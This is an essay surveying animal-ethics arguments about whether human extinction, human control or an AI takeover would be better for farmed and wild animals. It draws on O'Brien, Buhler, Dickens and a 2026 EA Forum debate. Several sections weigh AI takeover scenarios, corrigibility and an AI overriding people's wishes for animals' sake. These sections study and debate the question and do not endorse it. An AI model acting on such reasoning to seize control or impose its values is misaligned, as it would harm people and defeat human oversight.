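Of these longtermists, O'Brien (2024) says the most about extinction, in *The Case for Animal-Inclusive Longtermism*. O'Brien assumes that most wild animals' lives contain more suffering than well-being, which Browning and Veit doubt. If the assumption is true, human extinction could be bad for wild animals, because it would free up land for their numbers to grow and remove the only species that might one day develop the technology to relieve their suffering. That suffering could then continue for as long as the Earth stays habitable, perhaps another billion years. O'Brien therefore lists working to prevent human extinction among the ways people could help animals.

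O'Brien's own figures show how much this conclusion depends on the time period considered. One deliberately low estimate is that 10 trillion wild animals die each year, each after one minute of net suffering. That comes to about 19 million years of suffering annually (O'Brien gives 18.2 million). O'Brien puts the suffering of animals that humans exploit for food at about 16 billion years annually, more than 800 times as much. A higher estimate, with a quadrillion wild deaths, still gives less than 2 billion years. On these figures, extinction would be better for animals if only a single year is counted.

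Over a billion years, however, even the low estimate adds up to about 19 quadrillion years of wild suffering. Farming would have to continue at its present scale for more than a million years to match that. Suppose humans kept farming animals for another 1,000 years, causing 16 trillion years of suffering, but then had a 0.1% chance of permanently ending wild-animal suffering. That chance would spare animals about 19 trillion years of suffering in expectation, slightly more than farming would cause.

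However, humans might take wildlife to other planets, or contaminate those planets with microbes that evolve into animals. A 0.1% chance that humans would create one more world like Earth would add enough expected suffering to cancel the benefit. O'Brien proposes strict international controls on spreading life through space to reduce this danger. The case for human survival therefore depends on how strong the reasons are for thinking that future people would be more likely to relieve wild-animal suffering than to spread it.

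### Rights and past victims

Rights theorists start from the rights of individuals rather than from the total amount of suffering. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), the philosopher Tom Regan argued that many animals have a value of their own and a right not to be treated as mere resources, however much others would gain. On this view, animal farms must close, and larger cages are not enough. But humans have rights too, so killing a farmer to free the hens would ordinarily violate the farmer's rights, and killing all of humanity to free every farmed animal would violate the rights of billions of people. The right to defend a victim against an attacker would at most permit proportionate force against the people doing the harm, so it could not justify killing infants or vegans.

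Rights theorists usually treat rights as limits on what each of us may do, not violations as a total that we should reduce by any means available. A rights-based view therefore forbids exploiting animals and killing people, but it does not by itself rank a world with humans above or below one without them. This is so even though violations of animals' rights would end if humans vanished, since a lion cannot understand moral rules and so violates no rights when it kills a zebra. If people freely chose to have no children, they would violate nobody's rights, but the view does not require them to make that choice.

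O'Brien raises the possibility that humans owe animals amends for past mistreatment, and Delight Springs similarly asks whether we owe it to the future of life to stay and clean up our mess. If humans do have such a duty, extinction would leave nobody to carry it out. Extinction would also do nothing for mistreated animals that have already died, though they could not receive amends either. Any help would go to other animals, and it is debatable whether that would repay anyone.

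### Individuals or ecosystems?

Animal ethics is about individual animals, while ecocentric ethics gives value to species and ecosystems as wholes. In his land ethic, a well-known ecocentric view, the American conservationist Aldo Leopold judged actions by whether they preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the community of living things.

People often confuse concern for ecosystems with concern for individual animals, partly because they take a loss of species to mean a loss of animals. A 2020 report by the conservation group WWF found that monitored vertebrate populations had declined by 68% on average since 1970. O'Brien points out that the number of animals could still have held steady or even risen, since many small animals may replace a few large ones. May's essay combines both concerns by discussing factory farming and damage to ecosystems. Factory farming harms individual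 animals, but damage to ecosystems could increase or reduce the suffering of the animals in them.

Suppose that humans disappear from a continent. After a few centuries, forest covers the old farmland, the rivers are clean and rare species have recovered, including a frog. Each pair of frogs produces 2,000 young. Two survive to breed and the other 1,998 die early, many from hunger. When there were a million pairs, about 2 billion young died in each generation. The restored wetlands support 5 million pairs, so about 10 billion now die.

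An ecocentrist would consider this a success, because the frog is no longer rare and its dead young feed other animals. Someone who counts individual suffering would be glad that the farms were gone, but would also see 8 billion more early deaths in every generation. If the young frogs can suffer, and enough other species live as they do, the continent could still contain more suffering than before.

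The verdict could change again if most wild animals' lives were slightly good. O'Brien shows in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion* that if we rank populations by total welfare, a huge number of animals with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller number of happier humans. For example, 10 trillion animals with 0.1 units of welfare each total 1 trillion units, while 8 billion people with 50 units each total 400 billion. Someone who reasoned this way might welcome the rewilded continent for the sake of its individual animals.

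The two approaches also differ on what surviving humans should do. In *Long-term Future and Non-anthropocentric Value*, Sivula (2025) finds merit in O'Brien's core argument but wants longtermists to consider environmental values more widely. Doing so could make some of O'Brien's proposals harder to accept. For example, O'Brien hopes scientists will one day edit the genes of wild animals so that they suffer less, but an ecocentrist might regard this as the end of wild nature. Conversely, Toby Ord has suggested moving species to other planets before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. This would save the species, but O'Brien objects that it could condemn vast numbers of individuals to bad lives.

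Animal ethicists and ecocentrists differ most sharply over a disaster that destroys all life. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such a disaster could be positive if wild-animal suffering makes the present world bad on balance and nothing would have improved it. Human extinction that left nature intact could then be negative. An ecocentrist would probably reverse both judgements.

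## Would a human-controlled future be good for animals?

The worse animals would fare under human control, the stronger the case for preferring an AI takeover. Humans treat most animals badly today, but this may be a poor guide to a future with far more capable AI. Such AI could make animal farms unnecessary, but it could also help people farm more animals than ever or take animals to planets that have none.

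### How many animals humans farm now

Humans slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. That was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Most were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined.

Figures for fish are rougher because the UN records them by weight. Its total for 2024 was about 103 million tonnes of farmed aquatic animals, according to JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research centre. Fishcount, which converts such weights into numbers of animals, estimates that farms killed 133 billion fish for food in 2022 (range 86 to 181 billion). Its estimate for farmed crustaceans, such as shrimps, is 630 billion (range 310 to 950 billion). Neither estimate includes animals that died before slaughter.

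Insects may soon outnumber all of these. McKay and Shah (2025), in *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033*, estimate that farms killed about 1.6 trillion broiler chickens, fish, shrimps and insects in 2023, and forecast 5.9 trillion for 2033. Insects make up 4.8 trillion of the forecast, but that number could be from 1.6 to 17.8 trillion, depending mainly on which insect-farming businesses succeed. Much of the investment in these businesses is meant to produce feed for pets, fish, pigs and chickens, so insect farming could also help other kinds of animal farming grow. It is uncertain whether insects and shrimps can suffer, but if they can, the count of land animals leaves out most of the animals that suffer on farms.

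### Does human happiness make up for it?

The researcher Kyle Fish has estimated whether the good in human lives outweighs the suffering on farms. Fish multiplies three numbers for each species:

- how many individuals are alive at any time;
- their welfare range, meaning the distance between the best and worst they can feel, with the human range set at 1;
- their average position within that range, from −1 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best possible).

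The table applies Fish's welfare figures to rounded population figures.

| | Alive at any time | Welfare range | Average position | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 billion | 1 | 0.6 | +4.8 billion |
| Farmed chickens | 32 billion | 0.332 | −0.5 | −5.3 billion |
| Farmed shrimps | 230 billion | 0.031 | −0.4 | −2.9 billion |

In this calculation, chickens alone cancel out all human well-being, and adding shrimps brings the total to −3.4 billion. Fish's own calculation covers 1961 to 2021 and includes pigs, cattle, fish and several other farmed species. In it, total welfare stays positive and fairly stable for about 20 years, then drops below zero and falls increasingly fast. Human lives improved throughout, but the number of farmed animals grew so quickly that their suffering outweighed the gain. Fish tentatively concludes that net global welfare may be negative and declining.

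The result depends heavily on the welfare ranges, which come mostly from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. One critic objected that most people would rather give one human an extra year of good life than give a year to four chickens, and that more conventional weights would make the total positive and rising. The table supports the objection, since the total would be about +4 billion if the ranges for chickens and shrimps were a tenth as large. Fish replied that people's intuitions about other species are biased. This is plausible because most people benefit from cheap meat, but such a bias wouldn't show that the correct range for a chicken is near a third of a human's.

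The average positions are also rough judgements. Fish assumed that human welfare rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over the period and that the welfare of each farmed species stayed the same. The second assumption probably makes the decline look too small, because farms became more crowded. Most seriously, the calculation leaves out wild animals, and including them could reverse both the sign and the trend.

The estimate matters most to people who think happiness can make up for suffering. A strong negative utilitarian would ignore the +4.8 billion for humans and consider the present world very bad, whatever exact moral weight chickens are given. The estimate also describes a trend only up to 2021, which advanced AI could break.

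### The debate of March 2026

From 23 to 29 March 2026, members of the Effective Altruism Forum debated the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals" (EA Forum, *AGI & Animals Debate Week*, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or surpasses humans at almost every cognitive task.

The wording of the debate statement changed twice. The organiser, Tremlett (2026), first proposed a statement about "other sentient beings", which would have included digital minds, in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*. The next version, in *Announcing*, was that AGI would "probably" go well for animals, with "probably" meaning a 70% chance. A reader pointed out that this did not suit a sliding scale from full disagreement to full agreement, because someone who put the chance at 60% should fully disagree and someone who put it at 80%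 should fully agree, leaving the positions in between with no clear meaning. Tremlett then removed "probably" from the statement.

Voters were divided. Steven Rouk, who took part, described the final chart as showing a slight majority for disagreement, with clusters at "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree" and very few people at "mostly agree". The comments also leaned towards disagreement, according to a summary by the AI model Claude that Tremlett posted in *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)* (2026) three days before voting closed. These voters chose to take part, and many already worked on animal welfare or AI, so the result is weak evidence of what people in general believe.

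In *AGI & Animals*, the debate's discussion thread, Tremlett (2026) deliberately left "AGI" and "goes well" undefined and asked voters to explain their reasoning. The most common reason for disagreeing was that industrialisation made most people richer but also produced factory farms, so technology that serves human purposes has no general tendency to help animals. Others feared that AI would lock in today's values or help people spread wildlife to other planets. Voters who agreed expected abundant wealth and better substitutes to make animal farming pointless, and some thought that a very capable AI would advise people to treat animals better. A few refused to lean either way, including Jim Buhler, who thinks nobody can reliably weigh so many conflicting considerations.

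Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, pointed out two readings of the statement that if AGI goes well for humans, it will go well for animals. On the causal reading, whatever makes AGI go well for humans also makes it go well for animals. Wildeford doubted this, because developers might align AI with the human values of the 2020s. On the evidential reading, learning that AGI had gone well for humans would be a reason to expect that animals were doing well too. This is easier to believe, since such a world would probably be rich and technologically advanced, and might have little use for farms. The evidential reading is more relevant to judging a human-controlled future, while the causal one is more relevant to deciding whether ordinary AI safety work is enough.

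### Why one estimate is 30% and another is 70%

Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the research group Wild Animal Initiative, puts the chance that AGI goes well for animals, given that it goes well for humans, at about 30%. This estimate is lower than the 50% a person with no information might start at, mainly because of the likely aims of alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend.

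AI developers train models on human writing and then adjust them using human feedback. If developers consider an AI aligned when it reflects the values of an average person, the AI will probably accept what that person accepts. Most people buy meat from factory farms, and few think about suffering in nature. An AI that neglected animals would then be working as intended, which is why Eckerström Liedholm calls indifference to animals something like a feature of current alignment efforts. But people also express concern for farmed and wild animals in surveys, so how an aligned AI treats animals could depend on whether it learns more from what people say or from what they buy.

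Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, reaches 70% for aligned superintelligence. Dickens first divides the future into five possibilities:

- 15%: alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and extensions of today's methods work;
- 15%: superintelligence takes a long time to arrive;
- 15%: humanity decides together not to build it;
- 15%: nothing dramatic happens, perhaps because this whole way of thinking is mistaken;
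- 40%: misaligned AI kills everyone.

If superintelligence is slow to arrive or humanity holds back, researchers might have time for a deeper solution. The example Dickens gives is coherent extrapolated volition, an old proposal for an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Dickens gives such a solution an 80% chance of being good for animals, because people who reflected carefully would probably object to factory farming. Today's methods get 50%, since Dickens sees no strong reason to expect either result. The calculation is:

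(30% × 80% + 15% × 50%) ÷ (30% + 15%) = 31.5% ÷ 45% = 70%

Dividing by 45% restricts the estimate to futures in which alignment succeeds, where the deeper solution gets two-thirds of the weight. If it got only one-third, the estimate would fall to 60%, and if today's methods were the only ones that ever worked, it would be 50%. An estimate of 30% would require lower chances of a good outcome for animals under each solution, for example 35% with a deeper solution and 20% with today's methods.

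Part of the gap comes from what the two writers count as going well. Eckerström Liedholm says that AGI goes well for humans if they end up at least as well off as they are now, which includes mediocre futures much like the present. It goes well for animals only if the ratio of good experiences to bad ones rises meaningfully and the good outweighs the bad. A future that left humans as they are and halved the suffering on farms could count as good for humans but not for animals. Dickens gives no such definitions and considers only futures in which people have successfully aligned a superintelligence.

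Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans are at least as well off as today in 100 possible futures. In 60 of them, life goes on much as before, and animals do well in only 2 of those. In the other 40, people have aligned a superintelligence, and animals do well in 28. Animals then do well in 30% of all 100 futures, but in 70% of the 40 with an aligned superintelligence. Two people who agree about all 100 futures could therefore still give the two published answers, if one is considering all of them and the other only those with an aligned superintelligence.

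The writers also disagree about which kind of alignment is likely to succeed. Eckerström Liedholm expects successful alignment to produce an AI with values close to those of present-day humans, but would reconsider if it became clear that obeying people's current preferences could not make AGI go well even for humans. Dickens already suspects that it could not. He thinks the methods most likely to keep working at very high levels of capability are also the ones most likely to help animals, so AI will probably be good for everyone or bad for everyone. A future that is good for humans and bad for animals would come about mainly if today's methods unexpectedly worked, which Dickens does not rule out because most alignment research goes into them.

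Neither number is the probability that a human-controlled future would be good for animals. Dickens's formula leaves out the 15% of cases in which nothing dramatic happens, even though humans would stay in control and might still have factory farms. If animals had a 20% chance of doing well in those cases, including them would lower the answer from 70% to 57.5%. A probability also doesn't measure how good or bad each outcome would be. Tristan Katz, who gave a 20% chance of a good result for animals, added that this would be a terrible gamble.

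### Would cultivated meat end animal farming?

Many optimists expect AI to make cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, so good and cheap that farms close. Hannah McKay of Rethink Priorities challenged this expectation in a post from the Forum's debate. For that to happen, scientists would have to solve the remaining technical problems, companies build enough factories, regulators approve the products, governments lift existing bans, and consumers want the meat.

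McKay uses an example to show how quickly the odds fall when every step must succeed. Suppose the chances of success are 95% for the science, 85% for manufacturing, 50% for faster regulation, 40% for political opposition easing and 70% for consumer acceptance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is about 11%. McKay doesn't offer these numbers as a forecast, and the steps probably affect one another. For example, a cheap product that people liked in one country would put pressure on governments elsewhere to allow it. If political opposition always eased once the other four steps had succeeded, the chance of all five succeeding would rise to about 28%.

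AI seems likely to help most with the technical steps of making cultivated meat. Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat* finds that current tools can help design the liquid that cells grow in and control conditions in the tanks, but have no obvious use in winning over hostile politicians or wary consumers. Conventional meat producers can use AI too, and they have more data and money. This assessment covers only about five years and assumes AGI does not arrive in that time.

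Even much more powerful AI might not end factory farming. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* gives an 80% chance that transformative AI would lead to cultivated meat, but only a 40% chance that this meat, or another product made without living animals, would then supply most of the market, for an overall chance of 32%. The robots and biological knowledge that made cultivated meat cheap would also make animal farming cheaper. A millionaire choosing between a year's supply of conventional meat for $10 and cultivated meat for $10.25 would ignore the price and buy whichever seemed more appealing, and many people prefer food that seems natural.

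According to the same essay, this wealth might help animals. Farmers crowd animals together because space and care cost money, and a very rich society could afford to treat animals well even if it kept eating them. But people already decline to pay for some very cheap improvements, so falling costs alone may not be enough.

Cultivated meat might also help the most numerous farmed animals least. Cattle use much of their feed to grow bones, keep warm and move, so growing only the meat could save a lot of feed. Shrimps waste much less, so cultivated shrimp may never be cheaper than farmed shrimp. Even if cultivated meat replaced beef, people might still farm hundreds of billions of shrimps.

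All of these forecasts assume that future people resemble today's shoppers. Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, thinks that either AI progress will slow down or superintelligence will make the future radically strange, with digital minds and structures built around stars to capture energy. On this view, superintelligence is unlikely to coexist with familiar supermarkets and food regulators. Several AI safety researchers who responded to the pessimistic essay similarly expect biological humans to be a small minority in the long run, if any remain. That would probably end most farming, but the effects on wild animals and animals inside computer simulations would be largely unclear. McKay's obstacles would still matter if AI progress slowed, or for as long as present institutions lasted.

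### Moral progress and value lock-in

Better attitudes to animals have not yet offset the growing demand for meat, but Erich Grunewald argued in Tremlett's thread that they eventually might. Meat is already tasty, cheap and convenient, so new technology can improve it only a little, but it can improve the alternatives much more. Grunewald compared this with the Industrial Revolution, which probably made many people worse off at first and most people better off later. On this account, factory farms belong to a bad period between people coming to care about animals and being able to act on that concern with little sacrifice.

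Value lock-in could fix society's values before concern for animals had changed much. Eckerström Liedholm therefore expects an early AGI to be worse for animals than a late one, because people would have less time to change their minds or to work out what animals need. But if a society had already abolished factory farming and come to care about wild animals, locking in its values could protect animals from a later relapse.

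Dickens thinks that an aligned superintelligence would need either locked-in values or corrigibility, meaning it would do what the people in charge say and let them change its goals. Corrigible AI would allow moral progress, but the treatment of animals would depend on whoever gave the orders, and they might care less about animals than the public does.

How much locking in present values would harm animals depends on what would have happened otherwise. Katz distinguishes two cases. Lock-in would be a disaster for animals if people would gradually have come to care about wild animals, but it would make little difference if that concern would never have spread.

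AI developers' published principles give some idea of the values they are trying to instil in their models. Eckerström Liedholm cites a review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI, only two of which explicitly mentioned animal welfare. The AI company Anthropic has since added animal welfare to Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and act. The constitution, as quoted by Dickens in March 2026, includes "Welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" among the many values that Claude should weigh.

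Including animals on that list does not determine what an AI would do when their interests conflict with people's wishes. Dickens guesses that an AI following the constitution would not ban factory farming against the will of the people it serves. He also doubts that anyone should build an AI that would, since one willing to impose its moral views could cause a catastrophe if those views were even slightly wrong. Eckerström Liedholm worries that an AI that adds up welfare across species, including vast numbers of tiny animals, might treat the death of every human as a minor harm compared with the benefit of improving the lives of tiny crustaceans called copepods. People who want AI to protect animals therefore have to ask for an AI that cares about animals but would not sacrifice humanity for them.

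### Animals on other planets and in simulations

Eckerström Liedholm points out that humans could at most remove all the animal suffering that would otherwise occur on Earth. But they could spread wildlife to a very large number of planets and run a very large number of simulations containing animals. O'Brien's calculation involved only one more world like Earth. With 1,000 such worlds, a 1-in-1,000 chance of settling them all would add as much expected suffering as ending all animal suffering on Earth would remove.

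Whether this is bad depends on how much weight one gives to suffering. Suppose that each new planet would contain 100 units of animal happiness and either 90 or 110 units of suffering, with equal probability. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would value each planet at +10 or −10, which averages zero, so settling ten planets would be no worse in expectation than settling none. Someone who counts suffering double would value each planet at −80 or −120, which averages −100, so settling ten would have an expected value of −1,000. A classical utilitarian who is unsure whether wild animals' lives are good can therefore be indifferent to settlement, while a suffering-focused person who is equally unsure can have a strong reason to oppose it.

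It is unclear whether people would take animals into space. Aidan Kankyoku, who put the chance of AGI going well for animals at 70%, thinks settlers would be more likely to export factory farms than nature. Others replied that raising animals wastes too much energy for a colony on Mars, let alone a starship. Katz thinks ecosystems are the greater danger, because settlers might want living things to maintain a breathable atmosphere. People might also spread wildlife because they love nature. These reasons could weaken if advanced technology did the work that ecosystems do now.

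Animals might also exist as computer simulations, which would not need a planet to live on. Scientists might re-create the history of evolution in detail, and companies might sell digital pets. One participant in the debate imagined an AI copying 100,000 dog brains into a computer while developing an app that lets owners keep a digital version of a pet that has died. If the copies could feel, many might suffer from errors in early versions, and customers would never see it. This could happen without anyone being cruel, since most owners love their dogs. Eckerström Liedholm adds that most future experiences might belong to digital minds that resemble neither humans nor animals, in which case animals' experiences would be only a small part of the total.

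A participant writing as Jo_ thought that a human-friendly AGI and a rogue one would both probably be good for animals, but that the unlikely bad outcomes mattered more because they were so much worse. Jo_ guessed that a rogue AGI had at most a 0.1% chance of letting biological animals spread to other planets, and that a human-friendly AGI was at least ten times as likely to make other planets habitable. Jo_ declined to base any decision on these guesses, partly because digital minds could outnumber the animals and partly because aliens might settle the same planets if humans did not.

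## Would a takeover leave farmed and wild animals better off?

A human-controlled future could be bad for animals and still be better for them than an AI takeover. Jim Buhler compared the two in *AI Safety and Cross-Species Robustness*, an essay of 24 March 2026 for the Forum's *AGI and Animals Debate Week*. The argument runs as follows:

1. Without humans in power there would be hardly any animal farming, so preventing a takeover adds to the suffering of farmed animals.
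2. Preventing a takeover is therefore good for animals overall only if it also makes wild animals better off, and by more than it harms farmed ones.
3. Nobody has given good reasons to expect this.
4. Therefore, we have no good reason to presume that preventing a takeover is good for animals.

Buhler concludes only that the benefit to animals is unproven, not that a takeover would be better for them. Buhler voted 0% agreement in the Forum's debate, but explained in the thread run by Tremlett that we should believe neither that AGI would go well for animals nor that it would go badly, so the vote should not be read as extreme pessimism.

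### Would a takeover end animal farming?

Premise 1 applies what Buhler calls the meat-eating problem. Saving human lives usually means more people eat meat, so more animals live and die on farms. This problem arises when a charity saves a child from malaria, and it would arise on the largest possible scale if someone saved humanity from a takeover.

Buhler thinks the premise holds even if people later give up farming. Suppose a takeover in 2040 would close every farm at once, while under human control cultivated meat would replace the last farms in 2070. Human control would then add 30 years of farming, so the closures in 2070 would not be a benefit of keeping humans in charge. When one participant in the debate listed meat substitutes among the possible benefits of AGI, Buhler replied that AI safety "cannot take the credit" for ending a practice that would not exist without humans.

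Buhler calls the increase in farmed suffering indisputable, which is too strong, since a misaligned AI could take power and keep the farms running. Buhler accepts this in theory but thinks it very unlikely, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather energy and raw material, but very few give it a reason to raise chickens.

That reply works well if the AI's goals have nothing to do with ours. But an AI trained on human writing might absorb the common view of animals as food, tools or ornaments, but not much concern for people. It might also keep farms to feed surviving humans. Redwood Research's rough guess of a 25% chance of human extinction after a takeover leaves a 75% chance that some people survive, and an AI that cared enough to feed them might give them the meat they asked for.

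Even a small chance that the AI would keep farms open would matter if its values could never change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that farms cause 10 units of suffering a year and would last another 100 years under human control, for a total of 1,000 units. Suppose also that a takeover has a 99.9% chance of closing them immediately and a 0.1% chance of keeping them open for a million years. The expected suffering from a takeover is then 10,000 units, ten times as much as under human control. The two totals would be equal if the chance of farms lasting a million years were 0.01%.

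However, humans could also make farming permanent. If human control carried a 1% chance of farms that lasted a million years, that chance would add about 100,000 units and again make human control worse for farmed animals. Premise 1 therefore depends on whether humans or AIs are more likely to make farming permanent. Humans probably are, since they like meat and most AIs would have no use for it, so the premise is plausible on average but not certain.

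Farming could also return if the AI disempowered humans and then broke down. *Human extinction’s impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* raises the possibility that another species would one day dominate the planet and farm other animals as we do.

### Four ways human control might help wild animals

If premise 1 is right, the case for human control rests on wild animals. Buhler considers four routes by which they might gain:

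- people create large numbers of animals with good lives;
- people prevent an AI from wiping out wildlife, and existing is good for wild animals;
- people deliberately help wild animals;
- people reduce the number of wild animals as a side effect of other activities, and those animals would have had bad lives.

Buhler knows of nobody who argues that human control would be good for animals because people would create happy ones, and expects that any happy beings people create in vast numbers would be humans or digital minds. One could reply that animals might make up a tiny share of such a future and still be very numerous. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you’re AI-pilled?* supports nature reserves throughout the universe and suggests that people could build beautiful ecosystems without suffering, perhaps by redesigning the animals as peaceful herbivores. But the essay warns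 that careless people would copy nature's suffering along with its beauty. Its guess is that a future with flourishing humans and almost no animals would be at least 90% as good as one with flourishing animals too, so even people who like the idea of such ecosystems might not prioritize them.

One argument for preventing a takeover that would destroy the biosphere is that wild animals' lives are good, so preventing it would allow countless good lives. Buhler objects that this assumes too much. Many people who write about wild-animal ethics think most wild animals would be better off never being born. One can reasonably doubt that view, but doubting it does not show that wild animals' lives are good.

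Buhler's draft paper *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* adds that more pleasure than suffering might not be enough. Its example is Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the endless torment of one child. The answer also depends on how much weight suffering is given. Some think a turtle's enjoyment of her food can compensate for the early deaths of most of her siblings, while others think nothing could compensate for an animal burning alive in a wildfire.

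A better version of this argument concerns the animals already alive when the AI takes over. The same paper argues that someone can oppose creating new wild animals without wanting to kill existing ones, just as someone can oppose conceiving a child in order to abandon it without wanting to kill orphans. Destroying the biosphere could therefore gravely wrong the animals living in it. But if we add up welfare over time, those deaths matter little compared with the lives of all later generations, which could continue for hundreds of millions of years, so the result depends on whether those later lives would be good.

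### Are most wild animals' lives bad?

In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature, partly because most wild animals die soon after birth, often painfully. Ng also offered a mathematical proof, but it contained an error. *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019) corrected the model and found that the balance could go either way.

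In the model, feelings motivate animals to survive and reproduce, so evolution favours a large gap between how good success feels and how bad failure feels. But feelings use resources, and each animal has a limited amount for them. If most animals fail, a capacity for intense suffering uses a lot of resources in total, because so many animals suffer. Evolution should therefore make each failure less painful.

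Groff and Ng illustrate this with a formula in which *n* is the number of animals that fail for each one that succeeds, *M* is the budget, and *α* measures how much feeling the budget produces. If *K* = (*αM* + 1)(*n* + 1)/2, the successful animal's enjoyment is ln *K* and each failing animal's suffering is ln(*K*/*n*). The table shows a species in which nine out of ten animals fail, with two invented values for *αM*.

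| *αM* | *K* | Enjoyment of the one that succeeds | Suffering of each that fails | Total suffering of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 20 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 7.2 |

Both rows have the same death rate, but the balance shifts from net enjoyment in the first to net suffering in the second. This fits the paper's suggestion that the balance may lean more towards suffering in animals with more intense experiences.

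Groff stresses that the correction removes one reason for pessimism but does not show that wild animals are happy. That reason may have influenced people without their realising it, because many works cite Ng's paper or other works that rely on it. Brian Tomasik replied that the model was only ever extremely weak evidence, and that watching animals and reading about their lives was a better guide. Buhler thinks that some theoretical arguments might be more reliable than such impressions. One is that evolution may favour suffering directly if punishment guides behaviour better than reward does.

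Horta's case for pessimism, which does not depend on Ng's proof, rests on the brutal way many wild animals die, the hardships they face, and the early deaths of most of their young. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, dispute all of this evidence. Predators usually kill quickly, since prey might otherwise escape, and shock may dull the pain. Rats that encounter cats become less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks opioids reverses the effect. Prey animals also change where they feed when predators are near, but this could be caution rather than constant fear. Browning and Veit add that other writers list wild animals' hardships in detail but hardly consider their pleasures.

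Browning and Veit also argue that even a terrible death is short compared with the life before it. This is convincing for large animals. One that lives for ten years and takes 15 minutes to die spends about 0.0003% of its life dying. But a young fish that lives for three days and starves for the last two spends two-thirds of its life dying. The argument is therefore weakest for the most numerous group, the wild animals that die soon after birth. They do not claim to have settled the matter, and they want scientists to measure welfare in the wild because without measurements people can only rely on intuition.

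Measurements might not end the disagreement, because it is partly about values. Tomasik thinks that other animals' pleasure cannot outweigh extreme, unbearable suffering, so it seems obvious to him that suffering dominates in nature.

### Are humans the only ones who could help?

O'Brien's case for human survival depends on the hope that people will one day deliberately relieve wild-animal suffering. In Tremlett's thread, the user OscarD went further, arguing that almost the only way for wild animals to fare well is for people to build a superintelligence that can reshape the natural world. If wildlife survives a takeover and the AI has no interest in it, nobody will be left to relieve its suffering.

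*Making a Stand for Animals*, a review of Horta's book, describes an argument that might persuade people to help wild animals. Most people think rich countries should help poor ones fight disease even when the rich countries did not cause it. Horta concludes that humans should likewise help wild animals with harms that humans did not cause. People already vaccinate foxes against rabies to protect human health, and Horta would extend mass vaccination for the animals' own sake.

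Alistair Stewart, another participant, argued that if AGI truly went well for humans, they would develop their moral wisdom and have the means to act on it, so they would end both animal exploitation and wild-animal suffering. But Stewart sets a very high standard for "going well" and thinks only a very small fraction of possible futures would meet it. People could stay in control without becoming nearly that wise.

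Buhler doubts that we can assume help on this scale. Even people who love animals may never worry much about suffering that humans did not cause. If they did, they would have to coordinate huge projects in ecosystems they only partly understood, and these could backfire. For example, a vaccine might save young animals that then starve. The benefits would also have to exceed the harm that people cause by accident, through painful pesticides, underwater noise and wildfires.

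People's love of nature might be an obstacle to improving wild animals' welfare. Dickens points out that a superintelligence could probably reconcile animals' welfare with people's taste for meat by inventing a cheap substitute. It is harder to reconcile wild animals' welfare with people's wish for nature to exist, since the nature they value includes predators and parasites.

The claim that only humans or their AI could help wild animals is probably close to the truth, but it doesn't show that they are likely to help. The same abilities would let people spread wildlife to other planets, which OscarD agreed was a big risk when another participant mentioned it. The claim also holds only if wildlife survives the takeover. An AI that destroyed the biosphere would end wild-animal suffering on Earth without intending to, although it would kill every animal now alive.

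### Would humans reduce the number of wild animals?

The most popular of the four routes does not depend on kindness toward animals. People clear forests and spray insects for their own purposes, which can reduce the number of wild animals. If most wild animals have bad lives, having fewer of them could reduce suffering.

Adelstein (2025, *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering*) thinks that arthropods, which include insects, spiders and shrimps, can suffer intensely. On this view, because nearly all animals are arthropods, whether humans do good or harm depends mainly on how they affect arthropod numbers in the long run.

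People have clearly reduced insect numbers so far, but several things could raise them in the long run. Arthropods may recover from mass extinctions better than other animals. Harsh conditions favour species that have many young and give them little care. Warmth also suits insects, which are abundant in the Amazon but almost absent from Antarctica. Life is sometimes more diverse after a mass extinction than before.

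Adelstein gives more weight to evidence that ecological damage lasts. After the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, plankton communities were unstable for 1.8 million years, and the number of species took about 10 million years to recover. Damaged ecosystems often produce less food, so they can support fewer animals. Adelstein adds that rainforests, which are very productive, hold far more insects than deserts, so productivity probably matters more than any advantage insects gain from harsh conditions. The effects of global warming should disappear sooner, within about 100,000 years. In the far future, people might spread suffering through space or end it on Earth, and Adelstein leans towards expecting a good result. Overall, Adelstein has "maybe 65% confidence" that humans will reduce animal suffering in the long run.

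Some of this evidence is indirect, because fossils are better evidence of how many species there were than of how many animals. It also may not favour human control over a takeover. If mass extinctions reduce animal numbers for millions of years, a takeover that caused one would reduce them too. Adelstein notes that whatever wipes out humans would probably do catastrophic ecological damage. The harm people have already done to ecosystems would also persist whoever was in charge. Human control would therefore mean fewer wild animals than a takeover only if the takeover let nature recover or damaged it less than people would.

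Dickens's *The resource constraints argument* has a similar limitation. It asks why future people would spend scarce resources recreating wild-animal suffering when they could use them for other things. But an AI with its own goals would have the same reason not to recreate it. *Alice and Bob on big picture worldviews* predicts that decision-makers will seize more and more resources whether or not they care about humans or animals. People might keep some wilderness because they love it, so scarce resources could leave fewer wild animals after a takeover than under human control.

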